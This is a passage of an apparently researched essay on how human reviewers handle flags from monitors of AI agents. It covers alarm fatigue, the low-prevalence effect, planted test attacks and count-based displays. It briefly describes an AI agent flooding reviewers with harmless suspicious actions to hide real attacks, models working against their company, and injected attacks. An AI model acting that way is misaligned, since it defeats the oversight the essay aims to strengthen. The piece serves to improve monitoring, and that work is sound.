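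The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. They may have been used to clicking "approve" in their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Part of the decline could also have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

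The results also show that a tired person adds little behind an automated check. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

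Many users had already turned off or bypassed the prompts, as some hospital staff do with alarms. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

Specialists who review flags at an AI company will probably do better than the testers, because reading transcripts is their job, whereas prompts interrupt testers who want the agent to get on with its task. Outside developers who receive an occasional alert during other work are more like the testers, but they see far fewer alerts and so are less likely to become fatigued.

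### When ignoring flags is reasonable

Ignoring a flag is right when reviewing it would cost more than the harm the review is expected to avert, even though the word "fatigue" implies that people are making a mistake. If a review costs $100 and catching an attack averts $1 million of harm, reviews pay off only when more than one in 10,000 catches an attack. That threshold rises to one in 1,000 if each catch averts only $100,000.

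Reviewers can learn from a long run of false flags whether they catch attacks often enough to justify the reviews, but only slowly. By the rule of three, 3,000 false flags in a row would make a reviewer 95% confident that fewer than one review in 1,000 catches an attack. At 50 reviews a week, this takes 60 weeks. The reviewer would then have good grounds to give up on flags about the smaller harm. For the larger harm, the reviewer would need 30,000 false flags, or more than 11 years of reviews. By then the company would have replaced its agents and monitors many times, so the early flags would be weak evidence about the current ones.

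Even if a reviewer used a best estimate instead of this cautious limit, a year of false flags would not justify a decision to stop reviewing flags for the larger harm. After that year, the lower of the two Bayesian estimates given earlier is still 1 in 5,202.

The more false flags reviewers see, the more pointless flags probably seem to them, whether an attack would cost $100,000 or $1 million. The same fatigue can therefore lead to a good decision about one kind of flag and a bad decision about another. Companies can reduce this risk by separating flags by the harm at stake, so that reviewers don't apply what they learned from trivial cases to dangerous ones.

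People may also respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for ignored alerts. At the invented company, probability matching would lead reviewers to open about 9 of the 10,009 flags. This is a mistake however serious the possible harm, because flags that look alike are either all worth opening or all not worth opening.

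Ignoring a prompt can also be sensible for the individual but bad for the company. A developer who reads every command carefully loses time and gets frustrated, while colleagues and customers may suffer most of the harm if a command deletes a shared database. Telling the developer how often commands are dangerous would not change these incentives.

Distrust is also hard to correct. A nurse who ignores a real alarm will often find out because the patient gets worse, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag on a well-hidden attack may never find out, and will remember it as one more false flag. The company can look for these mistakes by having someone else read a random sample of closed flags, preferably someone who hasn't already read many false ones.

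## The low-prevalence effect and planted test cases

A reviewer can open a flag, read the transcript and still miss the attack in it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike a reviewer with alarm fatigue, a reviewer affected by low prevalence does examine the transcript, but stops sooner or wants stronger evidence before calling anything an attack. Getting reviewers to open more flags would therefore not solve this problem.

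### How rarity affects people who are looking

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The low-prevalence effect also affects trained staff. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study in which airport officers searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The officers spotted threats better in that set and continued to do so in the fifth, when threats were scarce again.

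*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a more realistic test with radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists. They added the mammograms so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the radiologists' cases. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, where half of the cases were cancers.

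The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The radiologists also knew the laboratory session was a study, so the settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that people should have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They couldn't run a cleaner experiment because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would take too long.

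The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if one flag in 64 is an attack, as in the invented company's filtered queue, any particular kind of attack will be much rarer.

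### Stopping sooner or demanding more evidence

Researchers usually explain the effect with two thresholds. One is the criterion, or how much evidence people need before they call something a target. The other is how long they search before giving up.

There is good evidence that people's criterion becomes stricter when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

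Reviewers are partly right to be stricter about escalating flags when attacks are rare. The rarer attacks are, the stronger the evidence a reviewer should require before escalating, so even a perfect reasoner would miss a larger share of them. Strictness becomes a mistake if the reviewer doesn't allow for how much worse a miss is than a false escalation.

Low prevalence seems to have made the radiologists worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as well as stricter about what they flagged. Their false positive rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had only become stricter, the bell-curve model used earlier predicts that this drop would have come with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, but the actual miss rate in the clinic was 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also took these results as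 a sign that low prevalence had made people worse at telling the two apart.

One possible reason is that they gave up too early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Reviewers who stop searching a transcript early could miss an attack. In the search model described earlier, stopping after 20 minutes instead of 50 cuts the chance of finding one from 81% to 49%.

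Another possible reason is that their minds wandered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a T, their minds had wandered more often if Ts were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to the predictions in most analyses. They still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because the evidence against one was weak and conflicted with two decades of other work.

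When people's minds wandered, they took longer to decide correctly that a display contained no T. A company therefore can't assume that a reviewer who spent an hour on a transcript paid attention the whole time.

### When rare things make a category wider

Rarity can also make people less strict about what counts as an example of the thing they are looking for. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

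A reviewer might at first call only sabotage an "attack". After months without seeing any sabotage, the same reviewer might start to escalate agents that had borrowed a password to finish a task. This shift has the opposite result from the low-prevalence effect, since it leads to more false escalations and fewer misses.

Feedback seems to influence which way people drift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people widened a category when they got no feedback on their answers and became stricter when they did. People who keep answering "no" without feedback may start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for, whereas feedback keeps confirming that "no" was correct. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, feedback after every decision was associated with a shift toward strictness that was about one standard deviation larger.

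But concept change has appeared mainly in tasks where people classify one item at a time. In several recent search tasks, withholding feedback removed or weakened the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably make people more lenient than usual.

Reviewing a transcript involves both kinds of task, because the reviewer searches a long record for anything troubling and then decides whether what they found is an attack, an overreach or a mistake. The same person could therefore search too little and classify borderline behaviour too broadly. This is an inference, since the experiments tested the two tasks separately.

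The low-prevalence effect also complicates the advice to tell reviewers how their cases turned out. Regular feedback should correct a reviewer who overrates flags. But if nearly every case turns out to be harmless, the feedback may also make the reviewer so strict about what counts as an attack that they miss a real one.

### Long texts and images

Most of this research used images that people can take in within seconds. The comparisons in the meta-analysis involved medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. Levari used written research proposals, but people only had to classify them.

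The closest evidence on reading comes from email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

Each tenfold drop in the attack rate lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. Only about 0.09% of the flags from the invented company's monitor are real, which is about a tenth of the lowest rate in the experiment. If the pattern continued, reviewers would do even worse at that rate, but the study didn't test rates that low.

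As security software blocks more attacks, people become worse at noticing those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". A second-stage filter on AI flags should have the opposite effect, because it makes attacks more common in what reviewers read. The paradox would still apply if better training made attacks themselves rarer.

They also suggest that an attacker could create these conditions deliberately. An AI agent might take many suspicious-looking but harmless actions so that reviewers see fewer attacks per flag.

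Transcripts differ from both emails and images. An attack may consist of several steps that each look innocent, so a reviewer can read every line and fail to connect them. That reviewer has misunderstood the transcript, and making attacks more common wouldn't necessarily help. On the other hand, some misses in simple laboratory tasks happen because people press the "no" key too quickly. This is less likely when reviewers have to write down a reason for closing a case.

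### Remedies that failed and one that worked

The effect is hard to remove. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Reminding themselves that the target matters doesn't help people much either, because they have little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour, as Wolfe explains in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

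The evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, so a company that rereads a sample of closed flags should not assume that the second reader will find whatever the first one missed.

In another approach, researchers asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, rather than whether the target was there. This removed the low-prevalence effect, but the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had chosen was the target. Asking reviewers to name the most suspicious step in a transcript might therefore get them to search carefully, but they could still be too reluctant to escalate what they find.

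The remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues was to add bursts of frequent targets. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted 10 blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target, and told people after each one whether they had been right. People then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. However, they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one. In later studies, bursts did make airport officers and cervical-cancer screeners better at telling targets from harmless cases.

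The benefit fades within a few dozen images. An alternative is to scatter known targets through the ordinary work. For AI monitoring, a planted test case would be a transcript containing a known attack, placed in the review queue alongside real flags.

Many countries already require a similar system at airports, called threat image projection, in which software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who spots the image learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take further training. One study found that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are secret, so outsiders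 can't check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

### What planted cases do to a searcher

Becker and colleagues tested planted cases, scattered among ordinary ones, on students who were looking for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, and students received no feedback on these displays. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays. Each planted display contained a T, which the researchers circled in red after the student answered. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

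In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. Planting only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not the other. A possible explanation comes from eye tracking in a third experiment, where students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in planted displays but didn't look at more items before giving up.

A company that plants only test cases involving deleted files may therefore train its reviewers to find deleted files without making them better at noticing sabotaged research. Becker and colleagues raise the same worry about baggage screening, where threats vary so much that planting every kind often enough may be impractical. They leave open whether varied examples could teach people to look for a broad category, such as weapons, and say this needs testing on more realistic material.

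The last experiment tested planted cases with and without feedback. Students found more of the frequently planted letter even when nobody told them which displays were planted, so the cases seem to work mainly by making targets feel more common. Students who received feedback still did better overall, and the feedback may have helped them find the letter planted less often.

Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about these targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

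With planted targets, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, up from 13.5 seconds. They found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with blurred discs that imitated tumours gave a similar result. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets, and they did not recommend a clinical trial.

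In AI monitoring, making reviewers more lenient could be useful in itself, at least in the invented company's filtered queue, where the lenient reviewer made better decisions than the strict one. The unfiltered queue calls for a much stricter criterion, so planted cases could make reviewers there too lenient.

### Five planted cases a week

Suppose the invented company's reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, and 5 of them are planted attacks. Prevalence rises from 0.09% to about 10%, and nearly all the attacks they see are planted because real ones are so rare in the unfiltered queue.

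Over a year, the reviewers read 260 planted attacks. If they escalate 208 of them, or 80%, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate for such cases is between about 75% and 85%. With the same 80% after four weeks and 20 cases, the range would be about 58% to 92%. If the company spreads the 260 cases evenly over ten kinds of attack, it will have 26 of each, and the estimate for each kind will have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

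The company can now measure how often reviewers recognise an attack, which the earlier calculations had to assume. Its reviewers read 2,340 real flags a year. If they recognise at least 75% of the attacks they read and find none in a year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.17% on the positive predictive value.

The planted cases take up a tenth of the reviewers' time, so they read a tenth fewer real flags. To catch as many real attacks as before, they must recognise about 11% more of the attacks they see. If they recognised 70% without planted cases, they would need to recognise 78% with them. Becker's students improved from 70.5% to 78.9% on the letter planted most often, which would be just enough, but a quarter of their displays were planted, not a tenth. The company could instead pay for five extra reviews a week, which would cost about $26,000 a year at $100 each.

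Someone also has to write the cases. Anthropic's test set of 187 artificial transcripts would last about 37 weeks at this rate if reviewers saw each one once.

### Whether reviewers can tell which cases are planted

Planted attacks may look artificial. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted mammogram, but those mammograms came from real patients, with only names, dates and similar details changed. AI companies have hardly any real attacks to reuse. They can change a few steps in the transcript of a real task, but the edited transcript may contain inconsistencies that a real attack would not.

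Reviewers who read five planted cases a week may learn to spot these signs. The company would then overestimate how many real attacks its reviewers catch. Reviewers might also start to treat transcripts without these signs as safe, which would make them miss more real attacks.

As a precaution, the company could also plant harmless transcripts that staff have edited in the same way, as Evans and colleagues planted 50 normal mammograms alongside the 50 cancers. Signs of editing would then not reveal which transcripts contain attacks. The company could also ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the planted cases need to be harder to spot.

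Even convincing test cases could make reviewers complacent. In the unfiltered queue, about 99% of the attacks reviewers see would be planted, so a reviewer who finds a real one will reasonably assume it is a test. This does little harm if reviewers have to escalate every attack in the same way and software then removes the planted ones. Evans and colleagues used a similar safeguard, waiting until radiologists tried to file an abnormal report before telling them that the case was planted. A company should also tell reviewers which planted cases they missed, so that they can learn from them.

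Planted cases also change the meaning of any positive predictive value shown to reviewers. In the unfiltered queue, this value is about 1 in 10 if the company counts planted attacks and 1 in 1,112 if it doesn't. A reviewer who mistook 1 in 10 for the rate of real attacks would set a criterion of about 0.045 instead of 5.6 and escalate almost everything, so the display has to state whether the figure includes planted cases.

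If planted cases help by making attacks feel more common, a label giving the true rate of one real flag in 1,112 could undo some of the benefit. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planted targets and still became more willing to report targets, which suggests that disclosure doesn't remove the effect entirely. But they didn't see the true rate beside every image.

### What GovAI wants companies to report

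*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI publish too little for outsiders to judge whether their whole review process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but later filters may discard the flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

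GovAI recommends that companies report what share of artificial attacks reaches human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. With the strict reviewer, the invented company's whole process catches 64% of attacks, but the company would report 90% if it published only its monitor's score.

The other recommendations are to report how much of the agents' output the company monitors in each kind of use and how long it takes to detect an attack, and to make the artificial attacks resemble the real ones the company fears. If the invented company monitored only 90% of its agents' work, the 64% would fall to about 58%. Every figure depends on this resemblance, and nobody can fully check it, because a model working against its company may do something the staff never thought to imitate.

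If reviewers know they are being tested, or if half of the transcripts they see are attacks, they will probably do better than in their ordinary work, as the radiologists did. Companies that report an escalation rate should therefore mix the artificial attacks into the normal queue and report how common they were there. They should also report how many harmless transcripts the same reviewers escalated, since a reviewer who escalated everything would catch every artificial attack.

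## Natural frequencies, or stating the numbers as counts

The third premise of the argument for better displays is that reviewers who misjudge how often flags are real may judge better if they see the same numbers in another form. The form psychologists have studied most is natural frequencies, which are counts that all come from one population. Since 1995, they have repeatedly found that people work out a positive predictive value (PPV) more accurately from these counts than from percentages. Most people still get it wrong even with counts, but review software could do the calculation for them.

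### What makes a number a natural frequency

Here is the invented company's problem in percentages. An attack appears in 0.001% of all transcripts. If a transcript contains an attack, there is a 90% chance that the monitor flags it. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that the monitor flags it anyway. What is the chance that a flagged transcript contains an attack?

The example first appeared in natural frequencies. Of 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 contain an attack. The monitor flags 9 of those 10 and 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. How many of the flagged transcripts contain an attack?

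Solving the percentage version takes five steps:

1. Subtract 0.001% from 100% to find the share of harmless transcripts.
2. Multiply 90% by 0.001%.
3. Multiply 1% by 99.999%.
4. Add the two products.
5. Divide the first product by the sum.

With counts, a reviewer adds 9 and 10,000 and answers "9 of 10,009". The reviewer no longer needs the subtraction or the two multiplications, and needs the division only to give a percentage. The reviewer can also ignore the base rate without making a mistake, because the counts already include it. Only 9 flags are real because only 10 transcripts contained an attack.

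Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, define natural frequencies as the counts that result from dividing a whole population, or a random sample of it, into groups and subgroups. Each count has meaning only in relation to the others and to the total, so "9 of 10" alone is not a natural frequency.

Whole numbers can also hide the base rate. A designer could write that the monitor flags 900 of every 1,000 attacks and 10 of every 1,000 harmless transcripts. These counts give the reviewer no more information than percentages would, because rescaling both groups to the same size hides how rare attacks are. A reviewer who adds them up like natural frequencies will conclude that 900 of 910 flags, or 98.9%, are real. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports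 that researchers who disagree about why natural frequencies work still agree that rescaled frequencies are little better than percentages.

A "1 in X" statement, such as "1 in 1,112 flags is real", leaves out the counts behind it. Readers also have to remember that a larger X means a rarer event. When the company adds its filter, "1 in 1,112" becomes "1 in 64", which shows only that a flag is now more likely to be real. In counts, "9 of 10,009" becomes "8 of 508", so a reviewer can see that the filter removed 9,500 false flags and the flag for one real attack.

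### How much the format helps

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage first tested the format on a large set of problems in 1995. Students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were probabilities and 46% when they were natural frequencies. Hoffrage later gave 48 experienced physicians a problem about a colon cancer screening test. Hoffrage and colleagues recount that only 1 of the 24 who received probabilities came close to the right answer, compared with 16 of the 24 who received natural frequencies.

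Cosmides and Tooby got an even larger improvement when they rewrote the Harvard question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Johnson and Tubau report that 72% of participants answered the frequency version correctly, compared with 12% of the Stanford students who saw the original. But the new version also stated that the test catches every case and explained that the people tested were a random sample. The original did neither, so the improvement can't be attributed to the counts alone.

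Hoffrage and colleagues write that 160 gynaecologists went from 21% correct with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* adds that the gynaecologists had by then been trained to translate probabilities into counts. The 87% therefore measures performance after training, and a company that only changed how numbers appear on a screen should expect a smaller improvement.

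The best overall estimate comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, it covered 35 studies and found that people solved 4% of problems stated in probabilities and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced it. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson published in August 2026, still gives the same two averages and puts the usual range for frequency problems at 20% to 50%.

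*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier conference version of the analysis, found that the advantage of counts shrank when both versions of a problem came with a diagram. The advantage also shrank in "short menu" problems, which state the combined figures directly, such as the percentage of all transcripts that are both attacks and flagged. Those percentages need no multiplication, so this result suggests that counts help partly by saving arithmetic.

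Counts may also save time for reviewers with long queues. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* found that medical students reached correct answers more efficiently with natural frequencies and tree diagrams.

### Why three in four people still fail

Many people still get the answer wrong, which is surprising if the only calculation left is a single addition. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined people's written working. They gave 180 German university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in counts and one in probabilities. The students could answer with a percentage or a pair of numbers.

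In 49% of the problems stated in counts, the students converted the counts to probabilities before calculating. They converted only 18% of the probability problems to counts. Their success depended mostly on which kind of number they calculated with.

| Numbers in the problem | Correct when students calculated with counts | Correct when students calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
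| Probabilities | 53% | 13% |

Students chose their own method, but the better students don't seem to have favoured counts. A subgroup with stronger mathematical training got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for everyone else, yet was no more likely to use counts. Weber and colleagues attribute the choice of method to habit. German schools teach probability problems almost entirely with percentages and fractions, and people tend to stick with a method they have practised even when an easier one is available, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect.

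Engineers who review AI flags have probably formed the same habit. If a training document gives them the counts and asks them to work out the PPV, some will convert 9 of 10 into 90% and lose the benefit of the counts. Stating the answer as "9 of 10,009" avoids this, since converting it to a percentage still gives the right number.

### Training and how long it lasts

A company could also teach reviewers to translate percentages into counts themselves. In the trials below, people learned a method and then solved problems stated only in percentages.

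| Participants and training | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 tutorial: counts | 10% | 90% | 90% after 5 weeks |
| 2001 tutorial: formula | 0% | about 65% | about 20% after 5 weeks |
| German law and medical students: counts | 15% | 56% | 34% after 8 weeks |
| German law and medical students: no training | 15% | 26% | 25% after 8 weeks |
| Korean medical students: counts | 69% | 87% | 72% after a month |
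| Korean medical students: formula | 69% | 86% | 68% after a month |

The 2001 tutorial by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer led many people to believe that training in counts lasts. People who learned the formula forgot most of it within five weeks, but Fenwick and colleagues point out that this was partly due to motivation. When the researchers offered a reward for good results, people trained in the formula still got about 70% right, and some said they had deliberately practised.

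More recent trials are less encouraging. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues gave 515 German students either no course or one of four computer courses that each lasted about half an hour. Eight weeks later, students who had learned to use counts were only about 9 percentage points ahead of those who took no course. A course built on the probability trees that German schools use did about as well. A course that combined counts with a more elaborate tree diagram did better than either, so a company that wants lasting results should probably not teach counts alone.

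In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed 231 Korean medical students a 15-minute video on either trees of counts or the formula. The two groups did equally well, and a month later both were close to where they had started. The test was multiple choice and the students did unusually well from the start, which left less room for improvement. They also took the last test at home, where they may have tried less hard. Among students who had never studied the subject, those taught to use counts did better after a month (75% against 59%). Those who already knew the formula often kept using it, which again looks like the Einstellung effect.

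A reviewer who used the method every week would probably remember it better than these students did, but a developer who receives an alert every three months probably wouldn't, and would do better with the counts already on the screen. Training works best when people don't have to convert the numbers themselves. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students a two-page lesson on a simple problem and then tested them on harder ones. Students who learned with counts and were tested on counts got 73% and 81% of the answers right on two types of problem. Students who had to convert percentages into counts first got 40% on both.

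### The dispute over why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained the effect by evolution, much as Cosmides and Tooby did with the hunter who remembers past hunts. On this view, which psychologists call ecological rationality, a person given percentages is like a working calculator that can't read Roman numerals because it was built for Arabic ones. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that evolution had produced specialised mental mechanisms that take in frequencies and give out frequencies.

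Other psychologists, following a suggestion by Kahneman and Tversky, think that counts help because they make it obvious which groups are part of which others. The 9 flagged attacks are part of the 10 attacks and also part of the 10,009 flags, and a reader who can see this knows which number to divide by which. On this nested-sets account, anything else that makes the groups clear should help too, including better-worded percentages.

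The two accounts also differ on how much effort it takes to use counts. *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, tests a version of ecological rationality in which people process counts automatically against a version of nested sets in which they have to reason about the groups. If the processing were automatic, good and poor reasoners should do about equally well with counts. Instead, differences in how people think predicted their success, which favours nested sets. Fenwick and colleagues cite similar results for working memory.

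Girotto and Gonzalez also found in experiments that people did better, even with chances instead of frequencies, when the question asked separately for the two numbers they needed, the part and the whole. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training study in which students learned equally well from lessons about frequencies and lessons about chances, as long as both included diagrams.

But visible groups don't explain everything either. Three-quarters of people fail with natural frequencies even though the groups are visible. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports that people reasoned better when they could move the information around on cards, with probabilities as well as with counts. The improvement with probabilities is hard to explain if people need frequencies to reason well. Making all the groups explicit on the cards did not fully account for the improvement,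 which is a problem for the nested-sets explanation.

Defenders of ecological rationality reply that they already wrote in their 1995 paper that counts simplify the arithmetic and make the groups clear. This is largely true, and the argument is now mostly about evolution. Ayal and Beyth-Marom, in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a position on evolution. People do worse when a problem requires more mental steps, and better when the question asks for the same kind of number that the problem provides.

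The accounts differ on how well reviewers would understand a review screen that said "0.09% of flags are real attacks". On the nested-sets account, they should understand it about as well as "9 of 10,009 flags are real attacks", because it already names the right group. If minds are adapted to counting, the second version should work better, and a tally of the reviewer's own cases, such as "0 of your last 200 flags", might work better still. If good reasoning with counts takes effort, tired or hurried reviewers should benefit least from them. Designers can use counts without settling the dispute, because both sides expect counts to work at least as well as percentages.

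### Where counts stop helping

People who are bad with numbers may gain little from the format. Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those who scored high on numeracy. Steib and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, but in their own trial, students with better school grades in mathematics also gained more from the course on counts. Most reviewers at AI companies are probably comfortable with numbers, though the managers and customers who receive their reports may not be. Even people who are comfortable with numbers can get the answer wrong, as the future mathematics teachers and their fellow students in Weber's study solved only 36% of the problems stated in counts.

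Counts can also become difficult when there are several pieces of evidence. Hoffrage and colleagues gave 64 medical students problems with extra test results or extra diseases. The students solved 45% of the problems stated as counts and 7% of those stated as probabilities. In one problem, women had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. The counts version stated that, among women with a positive mammogram, 76 with cancer and 38 without it also had a positive scan. Students only had to add these two numbers to reach the answer, "76 of 114", but just 38% of them got it right.

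In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025), 329 medical and psychology students saw counts for only one test and then had to work out what a second positive result would mean. With one test, 36.2% answered correctly, but only 4.9% did with two. For the second result, they had to turn the counts back into rates and apply those rates to the people who had already tested positive, which brings back the multiplication that counts are meant to avoid.

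The invented company has the same problem, because its flags pass through a monitor and then a filter. If a screen shows that the filter keeps 5% of false flags, reviewers have to calculate how many remain. Designers should instead show the counts left after each stage, such as 8 of the 9 attacks and 500 of the 10,000 false flags after the filter, so that reviewers only have to add.

Schulz and colleagues also tested odds, which take only one more multiplication to update for a second result. At the invented company, getting through the filter multiplies a flag's odds of being real by about 18, from 1:1,111 to roughly 1:62. With two tests, only 10.6% of students answered correctly using odds, about twice as many as with counts. Students found odds harder to understand. They also rated the same test as more accurate when its results came as odds, which could be a drawback for reviewers who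 already trust flags too much.

Counts become unusable when there are many clues. Hoffrage and colleagues calculate that ten yes-or-no clues would require 2,048 counts, and twenty would require more than two million. A transcript can easily contain twenty clues. A reviewer can therefore use counts to learn how often flags are real before reading a transcript, but still has to judge the transcript.

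Reviewers may also want to know something other than the PPV, such as what share of all transcripts are both attacks and flagged. *How general is the natural frequency effect* looked at questions of this kind, about how often two things happen together. Fenwick and colleagues report that percentages often did better than counts on these questions, because only the percentages gave the answer directly.

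### Attacks too rare to picture

The rarer attacks are, the larger the imagined population has to be to keep the counts in whole numbers. At the invented company, 100,000 transcripts would include one attack, and the monitor would flag an average of 0.9 attacks, so the example needs a population of a million. If only one transcript in a million contained an attack, the population would have to be ten million, and 9 of the 100,009 flags would be real attacks.

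Large populations don't necessarily make the problem harder to solve. In one of Weber's problems, 10 people in a population of 100,000 were addicted to heroin. All 10 had fresh needle marks, as did 190 others. Students given these counts were right 51% of the time, compared with 22% for a problem about drunk drivers, who were a hundred times more common than the addicts. The heroin problem also had rounder numbers and a sign that every addict had, so this doesn't show that rarity helps. But attacks at the invented company are only ten times rarer than addiction in that problem.

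Understanding what the answer means may be harder. A researcher who reads 50 transcripts a week would need almost four years to get through 10,009 flags, so "9 of 10,009" doesn't correspond to anything a reviewer will experience. The designer can at least begin with the flags instead of the million transcripts, since the flags are what reviewers see.

Counts may also look more certain than they are. Weber and colleagues distinguish observed frequencies from those expected in the long run, and count both as natural frequencies. A company that has reviewed 2,600 flags and found no attacks can truthfully display "0 of 2,600". The count "9 of 10,009" is a forecast based on a guess about the base rate, but it looks like a record of nine caught attacks. A percentage can mislead in the same way, though it may be less likely to suggest that someone counted. The display should label its numbers as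 observed or estimated.

### A right answer is not yet a decision

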